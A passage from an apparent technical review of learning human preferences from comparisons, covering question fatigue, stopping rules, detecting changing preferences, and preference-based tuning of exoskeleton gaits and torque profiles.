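None of these studies measured whether a break restores the scale, but the possible benefit can be estimated. At 44 seconds per comparison, a five-minute break takes as long as about seven questions. If the break doubled a tired person's scale from 0.5 to 1, each later answer would provide almost three times as much information. The break would then be worthwhile if there was time left for more than about ten questions, assuming the questions don't become less informative for other reasons. If the break restored only part of the scale, more time would have to be left for it to be worthwhile.

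#### Questions that become more expensive

The software can treat each further question as a greater burden on the person, instead of modeling tired answers as noisier. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) did this in a simulated design problem with several conflicting goals. The program could spend its budget in three ways.

- Evaluating a new design cost 5 units.
- Asking for a pairwise comparison cost 1 unit.
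- Asking for an indifference adjustment cost 1.15 units. For this, the person says how much one measure of a design would have to change to make two designs equally good.

At each step, QUIVER took the action with the highest expected benefit per unit of cost. For a question, the benefit was its information gain. To simulate fatigue, Burnat made adjustments more expensive each time the program used one:

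cost of the next adjustment = 1.15 × (1 + *αn*)

where *n* is the number of adjustments so far and *α* is the strength of fatigue. The table shows averages over five runs with a total budget of 500 units. Regret is the utility lost by receiving the recommended design instead of the best possible one.

| *α* | Adjustments | Comparisons | Total questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 60 | 159 | 0.00 |
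| 0.05 | 53 | 39 | 92 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 47 | 42 | 89 | 0.13 |
| 0.15 | 38 | 32 | 70 | 0.14 |

At the highest level of fatigue, the program asked fewer than half as many questions. After 38 adjustments, the next one would have taken 7.7 units, more than evaluating a new design. The recommendations became somewhat worse, but regret varied so much between runs that the differences may be due to chance.

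The drop in questions may also depend on details of the simulation. In Burnat's main experiment, which did not simulate fatigue, QUIVER asked only 36 questions about the same design problem.

The simulated people never became less accurate, however tired they were supposed to be. Burnat acknowledges that real fatigue may increase the noise in people's answers as well as the cost. In that case, the program would overestimate the benefit of each late question, even if it used the correct cost.

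### When to stop

A fixed limit of forty questions is easy to explain, but forty may be too many for some people and too few for others. The alternative is to stop when the expected benefit of the next question no longer justifies the time and effort of answering it. *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) applied this idea to training data, comparing the expected improvement in a model's accuracy with the price of more labels.

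Bıyık and colleagues adapted the idea to preference questions by scoring each question on its information gain minus a penalty. The penalty can reflect how long an answer takes or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The software asks the question with the highest score, or stops if every score is negative. The researchers prove that this is the best time to stop when benefit is measured by information gain.

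Suppose that a question on the five-setting device is worth asking only if it provides more than 0.2 bits, and the person has just chosen 2 over 4. If they are fresh, the best next question is 1 against 4, which provides 0.35 bits, so the software should continue. If fatigue has halved their scale, the best question is 1 against 5, which provides 0.15 bits, so the software should stop, though it would continue if it ignored the fatigue.

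*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* reports that the rule worked well for simulated users in four robot tasks, stopping close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. But the researchers had used other simulated users to choose a cost that would end the session at about the point where learning leveled off. With a real person, someone has to decide how many bits of information a minute of that person's time is worth.

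When the goal is to find one good setting, measuring a question's benefit in utility is more useful. After the answer "2 over 4", comparing 1 and 4 would raise the expected utility of the recommendation from −0.79 to −0.65, so the question is worth asking if the burden of answering it is less than 0.14 units. Even a small improvement may justify several more minutes of questions if the person will wear the device every day for years.

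Such a search can stop too early if it looks only one question ahead. With the prior based on earlier users of the device, the software initially recommends setting 3, the most common ideal. One comparison of settings 1 and 2 can't change that recommendation, so the question has no benefit by itself. But if the person chose 1 over 2 twice, the software would recommend setting 2 instead. To detect this kind of benefit, the software has to consider at least two questions at a time, which takes more computation.

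## When the person's preferences change

A hearing-aid wearer chooses setting A over setting B on Monday, then B over A on Thursday. Tiredness could explain the reversal, or the wearer's preferences may have changed. The table lists four possible explanations, each of which calls for a different use of Monday's answer.

| Explanation | Example | What to do with Monday's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The wearer can hardly hear the difference and guessed on one of the days | Keep it at full weight |
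| Change of situation | They listened in a quiet room on Monday and in a restaurant on Thursday | Keep it and record where they were |
| Learning | Monday was the first time they had heard strong noise suppression | Give it less weight than later answers |
| Lasting change of taste | They have got used to treble and now want more of it | Discount or discard it |

Preference drift covers lasting changes of taste and learning. A preference that depends on the situation is different, because it returns when the situation does. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) mentions music listeners, whose taste in genres can vary with the time of year.

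### Why noise looks like change

Suppose someone's preferences never change, and they pick the option they prefer 80% of the time. If they answer the same question twice, the answers match when they pick the preferred option both times or the other option both times. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so nearly a third of their repeated answers disagree.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also found 68% repeat agreement. People compared two chatbot responses to their own past questions, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again and chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases. People with stable preferences would produce the same figure if they chose the response they prefer 80% of the time, so the disagreements don't necessarily mean that preferences changed. With only 75 comparisons,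 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%.

Agreement was 74% when the person had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Noise would produce this pattern, since people contradict themselves more often on near-ties. A small change in taste would also produce it, since slight preferences would reverse first.

Repeating questions after both a short and a long gap would help distinguish noise from drift, because noise lowers agreement equally at both gaps, while drift lowers it only after the long one. But this would take many repeats. If a person's answers match their preferences 80% of the time, and a quarter of those preferences reversed over the long gap, agreement would fall from 68% to 59%. Researchers would need about 450 repeats at each gap for an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

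The order of the answers also provides some evidence of a change. Someone who answers the same question six times, choosing A three times and then B three times, may have changed their mind. However, a stable person who gives three of each answer will show such a switch 10% of the time, because three As and three Bs can occur in 20 equally likely orders, and two of those (AAABBB and BBBAAA) have a clean switch in the middle.

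### Evidence from repeated judgments

#### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the largest of these studies, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life they would gain, their number of children and any violent crimes. The five sessions were about two days apart and had 60 comparisons each. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the features and the sides shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. The researchers analyzed data from the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

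On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and most often when each patient had several points in their favor. By the earlier calculation, a stable person who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time would give the same answer on a repeat 68% of the time. The measure somewhat overstates people's consistency, because the "usual" answer is whichever one they gave more often. Someone who chose all ten answers by coin toss would depart from their usual answer only 38% of the time on average.

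These figures combine repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, so they can't separate noise from changes in preference. In a second analysis that comes closer to separating them, the researchers fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models predicted the same choice between new pairs of patients. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12), which constant noise would not cause.

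For the 153 people who were less consistent than most on both measures, models trained on one session usually made more errors the longer ago that session was. This suggests that these people's preferences changed, although increasingly noisy answers would have the same effect. Models trained on these people's own answers also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models for the 147 most consistent people.

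The more consistent people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and saving effort, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor their later answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that these explanations can't be told apart from choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

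#### Ratings used to train language models

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a request to a chatbot is. Both use scales of about 100 points. They found cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items, and counted a gap of at least 15 points between the two ratings as inconsistent.

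In PRISM, 20% of such pairs (136 of 683) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, 36% were, but that figure included pairs of requests that differed in how harmful they were. For requests that meant the same thing, 29% of the paired ratings were more than 15 points apart. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, then gave 0 to a reworded version.

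The researchers then classified 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the person had rated the same exchange more than once. They judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference. For example, someone rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 14 others, the person seemed to have formed a judgment on the spot, and might have weighed different considerations each time. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion about the task and only one to a real but unsettled preference. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings.

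In PluriHarms, people who contradicted themselves more also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. However, Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing these people leads to a better reward model. Some of the inconsistency may also come from people using the rating scale differently on different occasions, which wouldn't affect a direct comparison.

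### Models that allow for change

Software can track changing preferences only by giving older answers less weight. If the preferences haven't changed, this wastes some of the information in those answers.

#### Down-weighting old answers

The simplest method multiplies the log probability of each answer by a weight that shrinks as the answer gets older. With a factor of 0.9, the newest answer has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the next 0.81, and so on. Twelve answers then count as about seven, because their weights add up to 7.2. Forty count as slightly less than ten, and the total never exceeds ten, however many answers the person gives.

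If the person's preferences never changed, the software is about as uncertain after forty answers as it would otherwise be after ten. Its estimates are better than that uncertainty suggests, because an average calculated with these weights is about as precise as an ordinary average of 18 answers.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to language models in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. They simulated a change in preferences by having one reward model choose the better response in older comparisons and another in newer ones. When the change was large and recent, down-weighting made predictions of the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurate. When there was no change, it did as well as the standard method.

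That last result may not carry over to one person's answers. The test in which preferences stayed the same used 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps, with a factor of 0.95 per step, so the weighted data were still equivalent to about 2,000 comparisons.

A sliding window is a cruder version that keeps recent answers at full weight and ignores the rest. In a smaller simulation by Son and colleagues, with 2,000 comparisons, it eventually reached similar accuracy but needed more training. If preferences are stable, it discards older answers that are still useful.

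#### Weights that follow a random walk

When utility is a weighted sum of features, the software can assume that each weight changes between questions by a small random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *q*. *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling* (2019) explains that Glicko, a rating system for chess players, treats skill this way. Uncertainty about the weights grows a little before every question, and each answer reduces it.

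Suppose a weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and each answer measures it with an error of 2. This is about the smallest error possible under the Bradley–Terry model at a scale of 1 if the options differ by one unit of the feature. If the model treats the weight as fixed, forty answers reduce the standard deviation to 0.30. If it assumes random steps of *q* = 0.1, the standard deviation never falls below 0.44, which the fixed model reaches after 17 answers. When a person's preferences are stable, assuming random steps would therefore mean that the remaining 23 answers do little to reduce the software's uncertainty.

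#### Time as an input

A Gaussian process can treat time as another input, so that answers from nearby times are more closely related. The covariance between one setting's utility now and another's at an earlier time is then the usual one multiplied by

exp(−*g*² / (2*τ*²))

where *g* is the time between them and *τ* controls how quickly old answers lose relevance. If *τ* is 10 days, a setting's utility today has a correlation of 0.96 with its utility three days ago, 0.61 with ten days ago and 0.01 with thirty days ago.

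If the person answers every question within an hour, the extra factor stays close to 1 and does almost no harm. It does more harm when someone whose preferences haven't changed returns days later. Even if the software had their exact utilities from ten days ago, these would remove only 37% of its uncertainty about today's, measured as variance, so it would ask again about preferences it had already learned. A longer *τ* reduces this problem but makes the software slower to detect real changes, and one person's answers can't determine the right value.

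In *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics*, Maystre, Kristof and Grossglauser (2019) modeled strength as a Gaussian process over time and predicted sports results better than competing methods did. But sports provide long match records, and a team's strength probably changes more predictably than a person's taste.

A Gaussian process can also take inputs other than time. If the software records whether the wearer was in a quiet room or a restaurant, it can learn a preference for each place and still share information between them. When preferences change with the situation, this works better than forgetting old answers, because the restaurant answers will be useful again the next time the wearer eats out.

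#### Detecting a change and starting again

Another approach keeps all the answers at full weight until there is evidence of a change. Kolpaczki and colleagues study this for dueling bandits, problems in which software repeatedly offers two options and records which one wins. The goal is to offer good options throughout. Their method, Monitored Dueling Bandits, reserves some questions for checking whether preferences have changed.

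1. The software goes through all the pairs in turn, repeating each one many times.
2. For each pair, it keeps the most recent answers and compares the number of wins in the older half with the number in the newer half.
3. If the two numbers differ by more than a threshold, it discards everything it has learned and starts again.

Suppose the software asks about the same pair ten times and raises an alarm if the number of wins for one option differs by three or more between the first five answers and the last five. A stable person who picks the preferred option 80% of the time has a 4% chance of triggering a false alarm. If their preference reverses completely halfway through, the chance of an alarm is 68%. With a limit of forty questions, checking this one pair would use a quarter of them.

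The method's recommended settings require far more answers. With five options, nine changes and a million rounds, the formula gives more than 400 recent answers for every pair, even if each change moves some pair's win rate by 60 percentage points. The method also requires the number of changes in advance. *ANACONDA* (2022) points out that earlier work on changing preferences assumed this number was known, and tries to avoid that assumption.

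A second method by Kolpaczki and colleagues, Beat the Winner Reset, doesn't require knowing the number of changes. The current champion plays one challenger at a time until either reaches a target number of wins. The target rises each time the champion beats a challenger and returns to its starting value when the champion loses, so the method can identify a new favorite quickly. The first target is 7 wins if the best option wins at least 80% of its comparisons, and 67 if it wins at least 60%.

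In simulations with up to a million rounds, both methods lost less than methods that ignored changes in preferences. The methods that ignored changes lost more after each one.

A full reset after a false alarm discards everything the software has learned from a person whose preferences haven't changed. A partial reset loses less. On the device with five settings, the answer "2 over 4" gave probabilities of 0.352, 0.352, 0.200, 0.048 and 0.048. If the software thinks there is a 50% chance that the person's preferences have changed, it can average these with the original 0.2 each, which gives 0.276, 0.276, 0.200, 0.124 and 0.124. Settings 1 and 2 remain the favorites, but 4 and 5 are more likely than before the reset. If the person's preferences hadn't changed, the partial reset still loses 0.29 of the 0.38 bits that their answer had provided.

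#### Forgetting only what has gone wrong

A person who starts to want more treble may feel the same as before about noise suppression. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes software that forgets selectively. After showing a user each response, the software compares the rating it predicted with the one the user gives. If the error is larger than usual for that user, it increases its uncertainty about the combination of features that led to the bad prediction and leaves its other estimates unchanged.

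The researchers simulated changes in preferences using the ratings in PRISM. For each question, the software chose one of four recorded responses and received only that response's rating. After initial training, they reversed all the ratings of some users, so that their favorite responses became their least favorite. The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, when half the users had their ratings reversed.

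| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| The same method without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Always choosing the predicted favorite, with updates | 0.601 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| No updates after the initial training | 0.541 |

When nobody changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and always choosing the predicted favorite scored 0.684, so selective forgetting cost a stable user very little.

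This advantage appeared in scores from the tenth pass through the same interactions. After the first pass, PEARL had no significant lead, and it was behind when only a quarter of the users had their ratings reversed. The method was motivated by partial changes in preferences, but the test reversed every rating from the affected users, so nothing the software had learned about their tastes remained true. After the initial training, the software learned from ratings, which show directly how wrong a prediction was, whereas a comparison shows only which option won.

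A smaller simulation by Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy shows why software has to keep trying options it has ruled out. Ten simulated users reversed their tastes while the list of ten options stayed the same. Software that always chose the predicted favorite scored 0.711, worse than random choice at 0.776, because it kept offering the old favorites and learned nothing about the alternatives.

### Spending a few questions on repeats

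A few dozen questions are too few to check every pair separately, but the preference model can combine the evidence from several pairs. Suppose a wearer returns for a second session, and the software repeats five comparisons, for each of which the model gives one answer an 88% chance. The table shows how likely three or more unexpected answers are.

| What has happened since the first session | Chance of three or more unexpected answers |
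|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| The scale has halved | 13% |
| The person's new tastes are unrelated to the old ones | 50% |
| All the preferences have reversed | 99% |

Five repeated questions can detect a complete reversal but miss many smaller changes. Three unexpected answers are a good reason to ask a few more questions before resetting anything, because a tired person sometimes gives that many even when their preferences haven't changed. If the unexpected answers all involve treble, the software can increase its uncertainty about treble and keep its other estimates unchanged.

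Near-ties are poor questions to repeat, because people contradict themselves on them even when their preferences haven't changed. It also helps to repeat one or two questions within the first session, as Keswani and colleagues did, to get a rough idea of how often the person contradicts themselves before their preferences have had time to change. Shuffling the sides on which the options appear and leaving some time between repeats makes the person less likely to remember their first answer.

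Repeating an earlier question can help show whether a person's preferences have changed. If the person contradicts their earlier answer, the model's poor generalization can't be the reason, as it could be for an unexpected answer to a new question. A new question with an equally confident prediction would provide more information about the person, but the software still learns from a repeat.

### Preferences that form during the questions

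So far, we have assumed that the person has a utility for every setting before the first question, even if it later changes. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. In the evidence that Ghafouri and colleagues summarize, people can choose A over B yet rate B higher, and they choose differently when a "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate". The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly related, and he concluded that many of them had no opinion to report.

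Most preference-learning methods assume that the person's preferences don't change. In *Preference Construction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe software that plans several questions ahead. Despite the title, they assume that the person answers according to an "intrinsic preference model" that already exists, which the software tries to infer.

If preferences form during the session, there may be no existing preference to recover, and the questions help determine the result. A wearer whose first ten comparisons all differ in treble may come to regard treble as what matters. With a different selection rule, the same wearer might have ended up caring most about noise suppression. In either case, the preference model would fit the wearer's answers. Consistent answers to repeated questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because people can keep following a rule they made up at the third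 question. Randomly assigning wearers to different sets of opening questions could show whether those questions affect their final settings.

Giving less weight to old answers helps if the person is still working out what they like, but it worsens the effect of fatigue, because the answers they give when tired then count the most. Letting them listen to a wide range of settings before the first question would reduce this conflict, because they would work out more of what they like while still fresh.

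Some preferences depend less on the questions, such as a wearer's dislike of a setting that makes the hearing aid whistle, which stays the same whatever order the comparisons come in. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that a changeable preference can be informative, since someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A that software can reasonably use. They treat a preference as more genuine if it lasts, stays the same when the question is reworded, fits the person's related views and predicts what they do. A fitting session can check the first three by asking more questions, but checking the last requires knowing which program the wearer uses at home.

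## Fitting exoskeletons to their wearers

Exoskeletons for walking are motorized frames that people wear over their legs. Wandercraft's Atalante has 12 motorized joints and does the walking for people who can't. Its engineers compute stable walking patterns in advance, and fitting it to a wearer means choosing features of the gait such as step length. Lighter devices at the ankle or hip add some torque, or turning force, to the wearer's own steps. *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world* describes ankle assistance with four numbers: the size of the peak torque, its timing within the step, and how long the torque takes to rise and to fall.

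Engineers usually tune these lighter devices to reduce metabolic cost, the energy the wearer uses, which they estimate from breath measurements. Breathing responds slowly to a change in effort, and the measurements are noisy. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured metabolic cost over four and a half minutes of walking per setting. At that rate, thirty settings would take over two hours. The three people in *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* had each spent more than 70 hours in such experiments.

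Metabolic cost also captures only one goal, while a wearer may care about comfort and balance too. Elliott Rouse, who led the ankle study described below, says in the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* that people are "very insensitive to changes in their own metabolic rate". The measure is no help with Atalante, because the machine does the work.

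A wearer can compare two exoskeleton settings without a breathing mask, but has to walk with both. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists finding good settings in few trials as one of the field's main challenges.

### CoSpar and the wearer's suggestions

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) introduced CoSpar, which combines comparisons with suggestions from the wearer. They tested it on the Atalante exoskeleton.

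1. The software chooses a gait by Thompson sampling, using a Gaussian process as its preference model.
2. The wearer walks with that gait for as long as they need, then says whether it was better or worse than the previous one. They can also answer "no preference".
3. The wearer can suggest a change, such as a longer step.
4. The software updates its estimates with both kinds of answer.

The software treats a suggestion as another comparison. Suppose the wearer has just walked with 13-centimeter steps and suggests "longer." The possible step lengths ran from 8 to 18 centimeters, and "longer" meant an increase of 20% of that range, so the software would record that the wearer prefers 15 centimeters to 13. For "slightly longer," it would record a preference for 14 over 13. The software can therefore get two answers from a single walk.

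Wearers who suggest a change to their gait haven't yet tried the gait they are asking for. In *POLAR*, which describes software that includes CoSpar, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who asks for a faster gait and then finds it uncomfortable. They recommend assuming that suggestions are noisier than comparisons. Suggestions always helped in CoSpar's simulations, but the simulated wearer always suggested a change in the right direction.

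Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits, chosen from 15 step lengths, so each made at most 19 comparisons. After five gaits, the software had narrowed the preferred step length to a fairly small range. Finally, each person walked with the step lengths that the model rated best, middling and worst, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched the model's. The chance of this happening with random rankings is 1 in 216, but the three gaits were far apart in estimated utility and therefore easy to rank.

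One of the three people then tuned two features at a time, first step length with step duration (150 possible gaits) and then step length with step width (90). The person's blind rankings were again consistent with the model after 20 gaits.

### LineCoSpar and six features at once

CoSpar updates its estimate for every possible gait after each answer. Six features with ten values each give a million gaits, far too many to update each time. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) found that CoSpar was inconveniently slow with four features and unworkable with five. Their alternative, LineCoSpar, considers only the gaits along one line at a time.

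1. The software finds the gait with the highest estimated utility so far and draws a line through it in a random direction. Moving along the line changes all six features together, in fixed proportions.
2. It marks evenly spaced gaits on the line and adds every gait that the wearer has already tried or suggested.
3. It uses Thompson sampling to choose one of these gaits for the wearer to try.
4. The wearer compares it with the previous gait and can suggest a change to one feature.
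5. The software updates its estimates and draws a new line, through a new gait if the favorite has changed.

With ten gaits on each line, the software would have to consider at most 68 gaits by the thirtieth trial, instead of a million. Thirty lines leave most of the possibilities unexplored, so the method works best when preferences vary mainly in a few directions, as they would if people who like short steps also tend to like quick ones.

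Tucker and Cheng's team also replaced CoSpar's probit curve with the logistic curve, which is less affected by accidental wrong answers and worked better in their tests.

After an hour of preparation, six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton each spent about an hour trying 30 gaits. The gaits differed in step length, duration, width and height, and in two angles of the pelvis. The researchers then had each person compare the gait the model ranked highest with four random ones, without announcing the test. Four people preferred the top-ranked gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one preferred it only once.

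The favorite won 20 of 24 comparisons, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The result for any one person is much less certain, because someone choosing at random would pick the favorite all four times one time in 16. The person who preferred three of the four random gaits had probably received a poor fit, but the researchers would need more comparisons to be sure.

The recommended step lengths ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 centimeters, almost the full range available. The researchers also looked for a formula that could predict everyone's choices. A formula that favored dynamic walking, in which the body is off balance for part of each step, predicted every choice of two wearers but only an eighth of a third wearer's. Another, which favored keeping the body balanced over the feet, predicted all of the third wearer's choices. These differences support fitting each person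 separately, but Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia, whom Atalante is meant to help, to have different preferences from these wearers.

### Tuning the torque at the ankle and hip

#### Starting from earlier wearers

*User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), by Ung Hee Lee and colleagues, tuned all four numbers that describe ankle assistance. The software started with preference data from an earlier experiment in which people had adjusted an ankle exoskeleton themselves.

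1. An evolutionary algorithm creates variations on torque profiles that earlier wearers preferred. A profile is the pattern of torque over one step.
2. A neural network, trained on the earlier wearers' preferences, ranks the variations.
3. The new wearer compares a highly ranked profile with the one they chose last.
4. The algorithm uses the answer to create new variations, and the network ranks those.

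Participants made up to 50 choices, and most were repeatedly choosing the same profile by the 45th. They then compared the final profile with ten random but plausible ones, and preferred it 88% of the time on average. The university reported 14 participants, but the published data cover 13, with three trials each.

As with any starting belief based on other people, someone who needed an unusual profile might not have come across it within 50 choices.

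#### Twelve comparisons in nine minutes

Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, used no data from earlier wearers and asked far fewer questions. Their hip exoskeleton applies one torque to help the leg swing backward (extension) and another to help it swing forward (flexion). An assistance profile sets the peak size, peak time and rise time of each torque, for a total of six features. The software generated 40 random profiles, and eight healthy people made 12 comparisons each. For each comparison, they walked for 20 seconds with one profile, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with the other. Each person therefore walked for nine minutes, not counting the time to answer.

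The preference model was a weighted sum of the six features, so it couldn't represent a preference for a value in the middle of a range. All eight people ended up with an extension peak near the early end of the allowed range, which ran from 10% to 20% of the gait cycle. The average was 10.9%. They may well have preferred early peaks, but this model couldn't have shown that someone liked 13% best.

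After a rest, each person compared their final profile with altered versions of it. Most preferred the original, but the check failed for four of the eight when the researchers changed the rise times. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people notice rise time less once the size and timing of the peak suit them. Twelve answers may also have been too few to find the right rise time. The alterations were large, so the check could have missed small errors in the fit. The researchers changed peak torque by 2 newton-meters, although the range during the search was only 3 newton-meters wide.

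People tended to choose profiles in which the motors pushed less against their movement. The researchers didn't measure how much energy people used, so they couldn't tell whether these profiles also reduced it.

#### Twenty comparisons at three speeds

*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that concentrates its search around promising settings. It tunes the timing and size of the torque at three points in the step, for six parameters in total. The software fits a normal distribution to the settings tried so far, giving more weight to those with high estimated utilities, and draws most of the new candidates from it. It draws the rest at random in case the best settings are elsewhere. It then scores each candidate by its estimated utility plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is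 larger when the software picks one of the two settings to compare, so that setting tends to be the less familiar one.

Five healthy people who already knew the device each made 20 comparisons at each of three walking speeds. A session took 20.6 minutes on average, including a final check that compared the tuned profile with random ones. People preferred the tuned profile in 90.7% of these final comparisons, and chose the random profile more often when it was similar to the tuned one. The paper gives both two and five as the number of final comparisons per session, so it is unclear how many the percentage is based on.

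Wearers used 14.5% to 15.4% less metabolic energy with the tuned profiles than with the device unpowered, and 8.6% to 13.0% less than without the device, but only two or three people took part in these tests. In two people, peak muscle activity was about 20% higher with random profiles than with tuned ones, which suggests that the tuning reduced effort as well as satisfying the wearers.

#### How hard the checks were

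Winning about 90% of comparisons with random profiles is not very impressive, because a wearer could find a profile that does so by trying a few at random. If they tried seven and always correctly kept the better of two, the one they kept would be better than 87.5% of random profiles on average, so six comparisons would be enough to match the 88% from the ankle study. Ten profiles, or nine comparisons, would give 90.9%.

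On the other hand, if a wearer mistakenly gives the wrong answer in a tenth of the final comparisons, even the best possible profile will win only 90% of them. A result of 88% or 90.7% could therefore come from an excellent fit or a moderately good one. Comparing the tuned profile with the average of other wearers' favorites would be a harder test and closer to the real choice, because a manufacturer could ship the device with that average. Having the same people search through random profiles for the same amount of time would show whether the selection rule helped.

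### Wearers who turn the controls themselves

A person can also adjust an exoskeleton directly. In a study by Schäfer and colleagues, published in May 2026, 11 healthy people who had never used an exoskeleton did this with a hip device. They controlled four timings, which set when the extension and flexion torques peaked and when the torque changed direction. They walked on a treadmill with the torque profile shown on a screen and adjusted the timings with a thumbstick until they were satisfied.

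Tuning took 10.9 minutes on average and never more than 16.2. People tried a median of 30.5 settings, for about 19 seconds each. With the settings they chose, they used 16.6% less metabolic energy than with the device unpowered, and each person's reduction was at least 12%. Schäfer and colleagues estimate that the reduction was 13.1% compared with not wearing the device. Tuning took about a quarter as long as in an earlier study that used breathing measurements to tune only two parameters.

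Personal tuning may account for little of the energy saving. Preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride, yet moving any one timing by 8% of a stride in either direction did not significantly change metabolic cost. Everyone started from the same profile, and on average each preferred timing was within 6% of a stride of its starting value. The starting profile might therefore have saved nearly as much energy, but the researchers didn't measure that. The wearers may also have been tuning for something other than energy, such as comfort.

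People often searched narrowly. They changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of their adjustments, and some explored a timing in only one direction from its starting value. This can miss good combinations. For example, a wearer may like having the torque both start and peak earlier, but reject each change when trying it alone because the earlier peak feels abrupt and the earlier start feels wrong.

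Choosing their own settings didn't make people feel fully in control, either. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, their sense of controlling the movement was 0.80 with the device unpowered and 0.49 with their preferred assistance.

#### Why the times are not a direct contest

The two hip studies took similar amounts of time, nine minutes of comparisons and 10.9 minutes of self-tuning, but they differed in almost every other way.

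| | Comparisons (Ramella and colleagues) | Self-tuning (Schäfer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 11 |
| What varied | Six features of the torque | Four timings |
| Peak torque | 5 to 8 newton-meters | Fixed at 12 newton-meters |
| Settings tried | Up to 24 | Median of 30.5 |
| Session ended | After 12 comparisons | When the wearer was satisfied |
| Time | 9 minutes of walking, without answering time | 10.9 minutes in total |
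| Check afterwards | Preference over altered profiles | Metabolic cost of preferred and altered timings |

In the comparison study, the researchers decided in advance how many comparisons to ask for, while in the self-tuning study, people stopped when they liked the result. The comparison study tested preference but not energy use. The self-tuning study tested energy use but didn't have people compare their setting with others blind. A direct test would have the same people use both methods on the same device, in random order, and then compare the two final settings without knowing which was which.

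Until someone runs that test, the choice between the methods depends mostly on the controls and the wearer. Self-tuning should suit a device with a few controls whose effects people can feel within several steps, and a wearer who can operate them while walking. It also lets the wearer return to a good setting without waiting for the software to offer it again. Comparisons should suit parameters that depend on one another or mean little to the wearer, because the software can change several together. They also help when someone can't use a screen and a thumbstick while walking, because the wearer can answer with one word.

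The two approaches can also be combined. The suggestions wearers give CoSpar are a limited form of self-tuning, and the neural network in the ankle study learned from people who had tuned their own devices. Schäfer and colleagues recommend that software guide the search and ask for the wearer's feedback. They also suggest letting wearers find a promising region by hand, then using a short automatic search to refine it.

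### Will the preferred setting last?

People can often find a preferred setting again. Before the 2023 ankle study, the same laboratory had people tune an ankle exoskeleton on a touchscreen grid, with the amount of assistance on one axis and its timing on the other. Schäfer and colleagues report that users reliably identified the profile they preferred, even without labels. According to the University of Michigan, people needed a couple of hours to discover what was comfortable, but could then find their settings within a couple of minutes.

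This is good evidence that the preferences were real, at least for two parameters and after practice. It doesn't show that a new wearer's first choice is equally stable. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* reports a less encouraging case. One person tuned an artificial ankle for comfort, walking with each setting for 23 seconds and ranking it as better or worse than the previous one. When they later compared the final setting with the starting one, they preferred the starting one. With only one participant, we can't tell whether the search had failed, their preference had changed, or they had needed longer than 23 seconds to judge.

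Wearers also improve with practice. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people kept reducing the energy they used to walk until they had practiced with an exoskeleton for about 109 minutes, spread over several days. In another, two 30-minute training sessions added 8.6% to the reduction. Schäfer's own participants had walked with assistance for only about 15 minutes when they settled on a setting.

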